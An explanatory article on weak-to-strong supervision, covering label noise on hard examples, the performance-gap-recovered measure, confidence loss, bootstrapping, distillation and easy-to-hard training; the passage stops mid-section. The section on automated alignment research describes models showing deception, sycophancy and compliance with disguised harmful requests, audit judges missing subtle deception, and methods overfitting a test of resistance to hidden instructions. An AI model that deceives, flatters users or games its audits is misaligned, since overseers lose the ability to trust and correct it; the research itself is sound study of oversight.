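# How weak labellers can supervise stronger models on hard examples

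## The problem: labels are least reliable where they matter most

Weak-to-strong supervision means training an AI model on labels from a less capable source, either a person or a smaller model. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "spam" for an email, the best move for a chess position, or a tick against the better of two replies. In most machine learning so far, people who know the answers have taught systems that do not. That changes once a model can do work its teachers cannot fully check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. The person who asked for the code cannot reliably tell whether it follows the request or is safe to run.

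People want stronger models mostly for tasks they cannot do well themselves, and those are the tasks they label wrong most often. Using specialists only partly solves this problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of physics problems that have objective answers but are so specialised that people with doctorates, or working towards them, can get as many as 40% wrong.

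The weak labeller, or teacher, is the person or smaller model that supplies the fallible labels. The strong student is the more capable model that learns from them. Ground truth is the set of correct labels.

### How a label changes a model

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, which comes next, the trainer gives the model an example, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the model's weights to make the label slightly more probable. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy, which for a single firm label is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that label. The penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.9. The formula doesn't account for whether the label is true, so if the teacher marks a faulty proof as sound, training pushes the student towards "sound" just as hard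 as if the proof were good.

Open-ended work such as conversation rarely has one right answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. A labeller reads a request with two candidate replies and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, is trained to predict these picks by giving each reply a score. The sigmoid function turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the first reply scores 1 and the second scores 2, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the second is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often.

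Training a reward model on labels spreads a labeller's mistakes well beyond the pairs they read. Suppose that labellers who cannot follow a piece of code tend to pick the reply with the more confident explanation. The reward model will learn to score confident explanations higher, and the model trained against it will then give confident explanations in response to thousands of requests that no labeller saw.

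### Errors that depend on the example

The harm wrong labels do depends on which examples have them. In the simplest model of label error, each label flips with a fixed probability δ, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely to replace it. A more realistic model lets the error rate vary with the true class, so that labellers mistake trucks for automobiles more often than for frogs. Both models assume that a blurred photograph of a truck is as likely to be mislabelled as a sharp one. Models of instance-dependent noise let the probability of each label depend on the example too, as P(label | example, true answer), so two photographs of trucks can have very different chances of being mislabelled.

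Errors in human labels depend on more than an image's class. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers to each image. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and all three workers agreed on 60% of the images. To test whether only the class mattered, Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the mistakes in each cluster with artificial mistakes that had the same class-by-class rates. The two sets should have looked alike if only the class mattered, but they differed, with a p-value of the order of 10⁻³⁶. That exact figure deserves little weight because the test reused the same images ten times, but the plots also show clear differences between clusters. The survey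 *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same conclusion from a test on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images.

These tests show that errors depend on the example, but not that they are concentrated on difficult examples. A more recent paper, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), tests the effect of difficulty more directly. It degrades images step by step and has a pool of models label each version. In one setting, it starts only with images that every model labels correctly, so any later disagreement must come from the degradation. As the contrast drops in a picture of a dog, the fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that looks like a black cat. Difficulty here raises the error rate and concentrates the errors on one particular wrong answer.

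Labelling errors do more harm when they are concentrated in hard examples than when they are spread at random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels. If the errors fall at random, any group of similar examples has about nine right labels for each wrong one, and the rule that best fits the group is the correct one. Suppose instead that 30 of the errors fall among 900 easy examples and 70 among 100 hard ones. The labels are still 90% accurate overall, but wrong labels outnumber right ones by seven to three among the hard examples. If those 70 errors have a common cause, they form a pattern that a student could learn as easily as the correct rule. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same teacher does not change the ratio.

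A labeller's confidence may not show that its labels on hard examples are unreliable, even if the labeller is calibrated overall. Many labellers can state their confidence, a person by saying "I'm fairly sure" and a model by giving a probability with every answer. A labeller is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the labels to which it gives 80% confidence. Suppose the labeller in the arithmetic above states 90% confidence on every label. Its calibration over the 1,000 labels is perfect, because 900 are right. But it is right on only 30% of the hard examples, and its confidence is the same on those as on the easy ones. Checking for this failure requires ground truth on the hard examples, which is scarce.

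### The standard experiment

Researchers can't measure how well a student model learns to answer questions when no one knows the correct answers. Burns and colleagues therefore replace the human labeller with a small model and use tasks with known answers.

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth for one part of a dataset. This model is the teacher, and its predictions on another part are the weak labels.
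2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the labels are right.

All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters mark against ground truth. The headline number is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

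PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. When the student beats the teacher, as it did in nearly all of the 2023 tests, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls this effect counterintuitive, and it is, because the student is trained only to fit the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

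PGR needs careful interpretation. Scores of 85%, 87.5% and 90% give the same PGR of 0.5 as the worked example, but the student gains only 2.5 points instead of 15. PGR is also usually an average over a whole test, so a student can get a respectable PGR by correcting its teacher's mistakes on easy questions while repeating every error on the hard ones. Finally, a large pretrained model may already outscore the teacher before it is trained on any labels. In the worked example, if the large model could reach 75% with only a written instruction, PGR would still be 0.5 even though the weak labels had contributed nothing. For this reason, Hase and colleagues measure gains from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

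Even so, the design is still in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses it with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion, and judges every method by PGR.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to human teachers, partly because small models may not make the same mistakes as people. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of artificial label with human labels on CIFAR-10 images, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of labels have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. At a medium error rate, labels from trained models were only slightly closer to the human labels (0.301) than labels flipped according to class (0.320) or at random (0.335).

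Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising future models may be harder than their experiment suggests. First, a future model trained on a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human labeller would say, including the labeller's errors. Today's large models have had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so the experiment may understate the risk that a model copies its teacher when the teacher is human. Second, the large models in these tests have probably seen similar questions with good human answers in their pretraining text. That text would contain no such answers for skills beyond the human level, so those skills might be harder to bring out.

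### What "hard" can mean

Researchers use "hard example" for at least five different things, and the choice of policy turns partly on which of them is meant.

From here on, unless stated otherwise, a "hard" example is one that the weak labeller is likely to label wrongly. For instance, a parent who never studied calculus cannot mark a calculus assignment that the child's teacher could mark in a minute.

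An example can be hard for the student but easy for the labeller. Most people can count the faces in a family photograph, including a half-hidden child, while software may miss the child every time. Burns and colleagues warn that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

A disputed example is one on which labellers disagree, or on which the student disagrees with its teacher. For example, two pharmacists might read the same handwritten prescription differently, one as 10 mg and the other as 70 mg. One of them may well be right, and the doctor who wrote it can confirm which. Disagreement can be detected without ground truth, so it is a convenient sign of difficulty, but it misses examples where labellers share a misconception and agree on the wrong answer.

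Some examples are ambiguous and have no agreed answer. Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish that were officially labelled "flatfish", but workers tended to label them "man". More expertise does not help with such examples, but changing the question or accepting both labels does.

Last, a labeller may have the skill to check an example but lack the money or time. For instance, anyone can see whether there is mould behind a bathroom wall once a builder has taken the wall down. Hase and colleagues put scientific experiments in this class because experts know a reliable method, but it is expensive.

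Real examples often belong to several of these groups. A subtle bug in a large program is hard for most reviewers to find and takes a lot of work to confirm, and reviewers are likely to disagree about it until someone does. Experimenters have to choose a measure of difficulty, such as school grade or puzzle rating, and a result for one measure may not hold for the others.

### Four policies and the questions between them

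A developer with a large stock of weak labels can treat the hard examples in four ways.

The cheapest option is to train on all the weak labels and rely on what the student learned in pretraining to override the errors. A more cautious developer trains only on the easy examples, whose labels are mostly right, and hopes that the skill carries over to the hard ones, a effect researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. A developer with a budget for specialists can buy expert labels for the hard examples, which are more accurate than the weak labeller's but much more expensive. The developer can also help the labeller judge the hard examples, an approach called scalable oversight. For instance, a second model can criticise an answer or break a question into parts small enough to check.

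Developers can combine these options, and often would, but each takes money and labelling time from the others. The case for each depends on the answers to three questions.

How much harm weak labels do on hard examples depends on whether the strong model corrects its teacher's errors or copies them. If it usually corrects them, the labels do little damage and paying to replace them is a waste. But if it usually copies them, these labels are the worst part of the training set, and even discarding them without replacement would help.

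Training only on easy examples and sending hard ones to an expert both require a way to tell them apart without the true answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes identifying correct weak labels as the key challenge once developers treat the problem as one of choosing data. Helping the labeller depends less on this sorting because a developer can offer help on every example, but that soon takes enough resources to make sorting attractive again.

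When supervision rests on a few hard examples, each labelling mistake matters more. One mistake among fifty expert labels makes 2% of them wrong, compared with 0.002% for one mistake among fifty thousand cheap labels. The fifty examples may also be unrepresentative, since they were chosen because a labeller struggled with them. A student trained on them could learn their peculiarities along with what is true of hard examples in general.

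## The case for training on all the weak labels

Training on every weak label takes the least work of the four policies. Its supporters think it can also work well, because a large pretrained model already has most of the skill the task requires. Burns and colleagues argue, for example, that a model that can write a complicated program should also have some sense of whether the program does what the user asked. The weak labels would then only need to show the model that its task is to judge code.

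Suppose the owner of a piano shop sorts 200 recordings into "in tune" and "out of tune" and gets 30 wrong, mostly ones in which a single string is slightly flat. A piano tuner who listens to the two piles will soon recognise what the owner was sorting by, and will sort the next 200 better than the owner did. The 30 mistakes do little harm because the tuner has a concept that fits the other 170 recordings and no equally simple one that fits all 200. On this view, label errors on hard examples have little effect on a strong student model for the same reason. The model would have to learn the errors one by one, and a short fine-tuning run leaves little time for that.

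An experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the idea that weak labels point a model to knowledge it already has. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers for an input. A probe works well only if the answer is easy to read off from those numbers. They fitted the probes with ground truth on several language tasks. On the pretrained model, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning on ground truth. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probes, accuracy rose to 78%. Training on labels with many errors had therefore made the correct answers easier to read off. The probes still needed ground truth, so the experiment doesn't show how to do without it.

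Burns and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but the benefit was gone once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, even though the teachers were well calibrated and their confidence was a fair guide to label quality. These were early trials without much tuning, but they favour keeping all the labels unless the teacher is barely better than chance.

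### Results on language, chess and human preferences

In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. For three kinds of task, they first fine-tuned students on the weak labels with no special precautions.

Students did best on the language tasks, which covered 22 public datasets on subjects such as sentiment, common sense and ethics. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes/no questions with the two answers about equally frequent, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The share recovered rose with the size of the teacher and the size of the student, and stayed above 20% even for very weak teachers and much larger students.

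In the chess task, the student reads the moves of a game so far and has to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and passed 40% only when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak teachers played worse than they had before any fine-tuning, when their only exposure to chess was game records in their pretraining text.

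The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train assistants, and it used OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT's reward models. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the gap between teacher and student was fairly small. It rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when the student learned to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, before it saw any weak labels. That fits the view that labels work better when the student is already familiar with the material. But people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so this extra training could have given the student some knowledge that the weak teacher did not have.

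The policy did best on textbook-style questions and worst on the task that resembles real use. Burns and colleagues left the reason open. The language tasks may have been unusually easy to elicit from the strong models. On many of them, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning, and their pretraining text probably contained similar questions with answers. To test whether a student can beat its teacher without such exposure, Burns and colleagues used image classification. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a model that had learned from pictures without class labels. The student was still much more accurate than AlexNet. This makes exposure during pretraining less likely to be the whole explanation, although recognising everyday objects is very different from tasks that no person can judge.

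### Rewarding the student for its own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the student lowers its loss only by matching the label. Burns and colleagues added a term, the auxiliary confidence loss, that also rewards the student for being sure of its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the teacher. For a yes/no question x, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), s(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", w(x) is the teacher's, and CE is cross-entropy. The student's firm answer, s(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. α sets the balance between the two terms. The formula amounts to training the student on a single blended label, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · s(x).

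Suppose a teacher gives a faulty proof an 80% chance of being sound, and the student gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student up towards 0.8. With α at 0.75 and the threshold at 0.5, the student's rounded answer is 0 and the blended label is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Training on the blended label moves the student from 0.3 down towards 0.2, away from the teacher's wrong label.

The arithmetic would be the same if the proof were sound and the student were wrong. The method therefore relies on the student being right more often than the teacher when they disagree. This is unlikely at the start of training, when the student has not yet learned what the task is, so Burns and colleagues start α at zero and raise it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

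They also reset the threshold for every batch of examples so that exactly half the student's probabilities lie above it, which prevents the student from satisfying the second term by answering "yes" to everything. But this step requires an estimate of how often each answer is correct, and is practical only when there are few possible answers. It has no obvious equivalent for tasks such as choosing a chess move or writing an essay.

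On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher supervised the largest student. The 25% is for the most extreme pairing, and is lower than the "about half" that Burns and colleagues give as typical of GPT-2-level teachers. On many of the datasets, the student came close to its ceiling. Tuning to the test probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Burns and colleagues chose their settings using smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out GPT-4 and most of the other datasets. For smaller students, however, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

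This is the 2023 study's best result for training on all the weak labels, but it comes from requiring the student to match those labels less closely. Supporters can fairly reply that the student still trains on every label and that nobody has to decide which are wrong.

### Several small steps

Bootstrapping uses a chain of models. The smallest labels examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh examples for the next, and so on up to the strongest model. The idea is much older than these experiments. Its appeal for AI safety is that people might only ever have to supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, and the models they had already trained could supervise the later steps.

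Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles, where students had learned well from slightly weaker teachers but poorly from much weaker ones. They put two intermediate models between the first teacher and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, most of all for the largest students. As the gap between the first teacher and the final student widened, accuracy levelled off with direct training but kept rising with bootstrapping.

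In preliminary trials elsewhere, the method produced small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. On those tasks PGR had not fallen as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from splitting the gap into smaller steps. A chain also can't recover knowledge lost at one of its steps. If each step recovers only a tenth of its gap, as in reward modelling, the student is still far below its ceiling after three steps.

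### How much students copy their teachers' mistakes

Critics of training on all the weak labels point out that a student that fitted them perfectly would reproduce all the teacher's errors. Ordinary fine-tuning should produce such a student given unlimited data and training, so the student can only outperform its teacher if it fits the labels imperfectly.

Burns and colleagues found signs of this problem during training. Overfitting normally means memorising particular examples after seeing them several times. In reward modelling, students with much weaker teachers got better and then worse within the first pass through the data. They had not seen any example twice, so they must have been learning something general about their teachers' mistakes.

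To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Burns and colleagues tested the student against ground truth throughout training and took its best result. This raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels. They call this "cheating", since a developer in practice has no ground truth to check against. A modest set of expert labels might be enough, though, because choosing when to stop takes far fewer labels than training does. The confidence loss also reduced the problem. When the gap between supervisor and student was large on the language tasks, stopping by ground truth instead of weak labels added 15 points under ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

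Agreement between student and teacher is a second measure of copying, and it is easy to interpret on yes/no tasks. If the teacher wrongly answers "yes" and the student disagrees, the student must have answered "no", which is correct. The share of the teacher's errors that the student repeats is therefore the student's error rate on the examples the teacher got wrong.

Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Its student gets 63 of those 70 right, along with 15 of the 30 that the teacher got wrong. The student scores 78, eight points better than the teacher, which is a success by the usual measure. But it still repeats half of the teacher's errors, and it gets seven questions wrong that the teacher got right.

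Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers at high rates on all three kinds of task, often well above the teacher's accuracy. Agreement can exceed the teacher's accuracy only if the two share some mistakes, so the students were certainly copying some of the teacher's errors. The errors did not simply cancel out, contrary to the most optimistic version of the view. Students trained with the confidence loss repeated far fewer errors. In a few of the most successful cases, a student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on.

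The finding most favourable to training on all the weak labels is that, on the language tasks, larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did. The larger students had more capacity to fit those errors, and they were likewise trained to fit them, without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for a pretrained model to fit a smaller model's mistakes when fine-tuning data is limited, and that much depends on how easy the errors are to imitate. If the trend continued, the policy would become safer as models improved.

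There are two reasons for caution. First, agreement with the teacher also fell in chess as students got larger, but so did PGR. A position has many possible moves, so a student can reject a bad one without finding the best. Open-ended work is more like chess in this respect than like a yes/no question. Second, Burns and colleagues warn that a human teacher's mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's.

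### Passing on what the teacher learned

Work from 2026 provides a clear example of a strong student getting worse by copying a weak teacher, and a way to avoid this. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, developers let a model attempt many problems and use reinforcement learning to make its successful approaches more likely. Large models take longer to generate each attempt, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to run this training on a small model and pass the benefit to a larger one.

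On-policy distillation is the obvious way to train on all the weak labels. The student writes its own solution, and at each token, or word fragment, training moves its probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. In effect, the student learns from a teacher's label on every token. Feng and colleagues tried this with a student of 7 billion parameters and a teacher of 1.5 billion. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the teacher scored 51.3%, and training lowered the student's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

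Their own method, direct on-policy distillation, uses two copies of the teacher: one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. For a response y to a prompt x, the training signal is

Δ(y | x) = log P_after(y | x) − log P_before(y | x)

The difference is positive for responses that reinforcement learning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Preferences the small model already had before reinforcement learning cancel out.

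Suppose that, halfway through a solution, the small model originally checked a special case 10% of the time and answered immediately 60% of the time. After reinforcement learning, those figures are 20% and 50%. A student that imitates the final small model will learn to favour answering immediately, since 50% is more than 20%. A student trained on the change in log probability gets +0.69 for checking the special case and −0.18 for answering immediately, so it learns to check more often.

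There is a mathematical reason to treat this difference as a reward. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, Δ equals the original reward divided by a constant, minus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The student can then train on Δ almost as if it were the original reward. The ideal outcome is

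P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)]^(1/α)

where P_old is the student before training, P_new is the student after it, and α (unrelated to the α in the confidence loss) sets how firmly training holds the student to its starting point. No one can work out the right α in advance, because the two copies of the teacher do not reveal the scale of the original reward. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust it automatically during training.

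The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row shows the small model before and after reinforcement learning, and the other rows show students before and after learning from that change.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

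The last two students started out better than the finished teacher, and both still improved. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 5.1 points amounts to one or two more correct answers on average. But every student gained in both years, and a second pair of teacher models, from a different training process, also produced gains. With the same number of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and transferring the change to the seven-billion-parameter model worked better than training the larger model directly, and used less compute.

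These results partly support the case for weak labels. A weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one, even one that already outperforms it. But the drop from 56.7% to about 50% shows that a strong student doesn't reliably correct its teacher's errors when the training signal covers every token. The supervision in these experiments also came originally from checked answers, so the method hasn't been tested with a teacher that learned from wrong labels on hard problems. Developers also can't apply it directly to human labellers, because it requires copies of the labeller from before and after training.

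### A weaker model designs a stronger model's training

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, a weaker model chose the training data for a stronger one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to address ten behavioural failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets.

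By the study's measure, this solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The measure resembles PGR, but its endpoint is a perfect score instead of the student's ceiling:

gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The 65% is therefore not a PGR of 0.65. If the ceiling were the released model instead, the figure would be 65/72, or about 0.90.

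Scores from automated audits, rather than weak labels, guided this work. Sonnet 5 proposed a dataset, the early Opus trained on it, and the auditing tool Petri then tested the resulting model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Solutions were dropped if they scored badly, made one of the ten failures significantly worse, or made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Sonnet 5 could therefore be wrong about most of its ideas and still succeed, as long as a good one scored well in the audits. When a labeller's answers go straight into the training set, no such check filters out its mistakes. By contrast, Claude agents in the April 2026 project by Wen and colleagues did work with a weak teacher's labels, and Anthropic reports that they raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97.

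Relying on audits moves the problem of hard examples to the judge that scores the audits. For their audits of smaller models, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to conduct the conversations and to judge them. A judge that misses a subtle deception will give the deceptive model a good score. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts, measured with the kind of audit that guided the search, so it probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Such an effect can be large. In another of their experiments, agents optimised a single test of resistance to hidden instructions. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2.0% on one similar test and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. The Opus audits covered ten failures at once, so a narrow trick should be less likely to score well on them.

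Chen and colleagues have narrowed their claims since first posting the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that researchers can already measure. They also added "largely" to their claim that the best methods preserve general capability. That change is fair, because in the main experiments, on small models, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on capabilities was too coarse to reject those methods.

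The study gives supporters of weak supervision evidence that a strong model may need very little guidance. In the small-model experiments, 74% of the methods trained the model on its own outputs. One model correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but went along with a document that gave the capital as Sydney. The remedy was to train the model to give its plain answer under pressure too, which didn't require a teacher who knew more geography.

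The Opus result is weaker evidence of this kind than the number of examples suggests. Anthropic's summary describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues instead compare it with published training pipelines for other models, which used about a hundred to six hundred times as much data. Neither comparison counts the early Opus's first round of supervised training, which included alignment data. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

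## The case for training only on easy examples

A developer who trains on all the weak labels relies on the student not learning from the wrong ones. Training only on easy examples keeps most of the wrong labels out of the training set.

Suppose a tax office wants a model that flags false expense claims. Its clerks can reliably judge a plumber's claims, but not those of a company with forty subsidiaries. The office therefore trains the model only on plumbers' claims, which the clerks label. It hopes that the model has already learned from pretraining how large companies keep their books, and that the plumbers' claims are enough to show it what counts as a false claim.

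Training only on easy examples differs from weak-to-strong generalisation, where the teacher labels examples of every difficulty and gets some of them wrong, as Wu and Sahai (2025) stress in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. The labels on easy examples are right, but these examples are unlike the hard ones that matter, so the student sees no evidence about hard cases, misleading or otherwise.

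When a student model trains only on easy examples, several rules can fit the data equally well. A greengrocer's trainee who has only handled Hass avocados may learn that dark skin means ripe. This rule works for every avocado in the shop but fails for the Fuerte variety, which stays green when ripe. Squeezing the fruit gently works for both varieties. Handling only Hass avocados gives the trainee no reason to favour either rule, so training only on easy examples works only if the student model tends to learn the rule that also holds for hard ones.

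In practice, training only on easy examples differs from weak supervision only in degree. Even easy labels contain some mistakes, and a developer without a measure of difficulty may have to select easy examples by dropping those whose labels the teacher was unsure of.

### Easy questions in place of hard ones

Hase and colleagues tested the policy in 2024 on four sets of questions with known answers. ARC contains American school science questions for children aged about eight to fourteen. They took high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. StrategyQA asks yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8k contains school arithmetic word problems. Their main student was Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant.

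The experiments used seven measures of difficulty, though no dataset had all of them. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from recalling a fact to evaluating a claim), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how much probability several models of about 7 billion parameters give to the correct answer, and it stands in for a labeller weaker than the student. The measures agreed only slightly, so a question that is hard by one may well be easy by another.

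For each measure, Hase and colleagues gave the student either easy or hard examples with correct answers, in equal numbers, and tested it on other hard questions. They also tested it with no examples. The supervision gap recovered, or SGR, compares the three scores, all of them on hard questions:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Suppose the student answers 50% of the hard questions correctly with no examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones. Easy examples then raise accuracy by 8 percentage points and hard examples by 10, so SGR is 80%.

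In the main experiments, SGR was between 70% and 100%. It was 96% or more on ARC, 97% on college questions when the examples were high-school questions, 79% on GSM8k and 72% on StrategyQA. On the college questions it was near 100% for students of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These students had eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and their weights didn't change. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on every collection except GSM8k, where easy examples did less well.

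Ten easy questions cannot teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. Supporters of training on all the weak labels also argue that labels mainly show a model what its task is. If that is right, a developer may as well choose the labels most likely to be correct, which are usually those on easy examples.

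The 70–100% range looks more precise than it is. When examples of any kind help only a little, SGR divides one small number by another. On ARC as a whole, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, so there were only about six points to recover. The 95% confidence interval is −21% to 165% on StrategyQA's hard questions and 19% to 139% on GSM8k's. On StrategyQA and the college questions, the improvement from easy examples is not significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.08 for both). The ARC results by school grade are much more precise, at 96% plus or minus 10.

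Showing the model how to set out an answer doesn't fully explain why examples help on MMLU and StrategyQA. Hase and colleagues tested this by writing prompts with trivial questions in the right format for each benchmark. Accuracy on hard questions depended on which examples the prompt contained, even though the format was always the same. They didn't report this check for GSM8k, where it matters most. Eight worked examples raised overall accuracy on GSM8k from 4.8% to 56.2%, and much of that jump probably came from showing the model how to lay out its working.

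Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models' pretraining text contained the hard test questions and their answers. If a model had memorised the answers, training would only have to show it what the task was, and easy examples would do that as well as hard ones.

### When hard labels are expensive or wrong

So far the comparison has assumed that easy and hard labels cost the same and are equally accurate. A developer would train only on easy examples because hard labels cost more and are less accurate, so Hase and colleagues used linear probes to repeat the comparison with unequal costs and accuracy.

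First they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so the same budget buys 20 hard labels or 40 easy ones. More often than not, training on the easy labels led to higher accuracy on hard questions. They based the two-to-one ratio partly on MMLU, which has 1,143 high-school questions in these subjects and 603 at college level, but the number of questions is weak evidence of what labelling costs. If hard labels have to come from specialists, the ratio could be far higher, which would strengthen the case for easy labels.

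They then gave the hard labels twice the error rate of the easy ones. On the MMLU questions, training on easy labels became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates that high are realistic for specialised questions. The experiment varied only how many labels were wrong, so it probably understates the harm from systematic mistakes.

### A larger gap in difficulty

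Transfer weakened when the training questions became much easier than the test. SGR on the college questions was 97% with high-school questions as examples, 74% with science questions for thirteen-year-olds, and 57% with science questions for eight-year-olds. The questions for the two younger groups come from a different collection, ARC, so some of the drop may be due to the change in subject and style. Even so, primary-school science questions provided more than half the benefit of college-level examples.

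In 2023, Burns and colleagues found a sharper limit in chess. Chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which rise with difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned models on correctly labelled puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training examples fixed and every label correct. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training set, although large models trained on easy ones often did well. Leaving out hard examples can therefore lower accuracy even when the remaining labels are all correct.

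### Training a judge instead of a solver

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It can take an afternoon to work out a wedding seating plan that keeps feuding relatives apart, but only a minute to check it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, therefore used labels on easy problems to train a model that judges solutions, on the theory that judging would generalize to hard problems better than solving.

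The experiments used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The models could learn from worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but had only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

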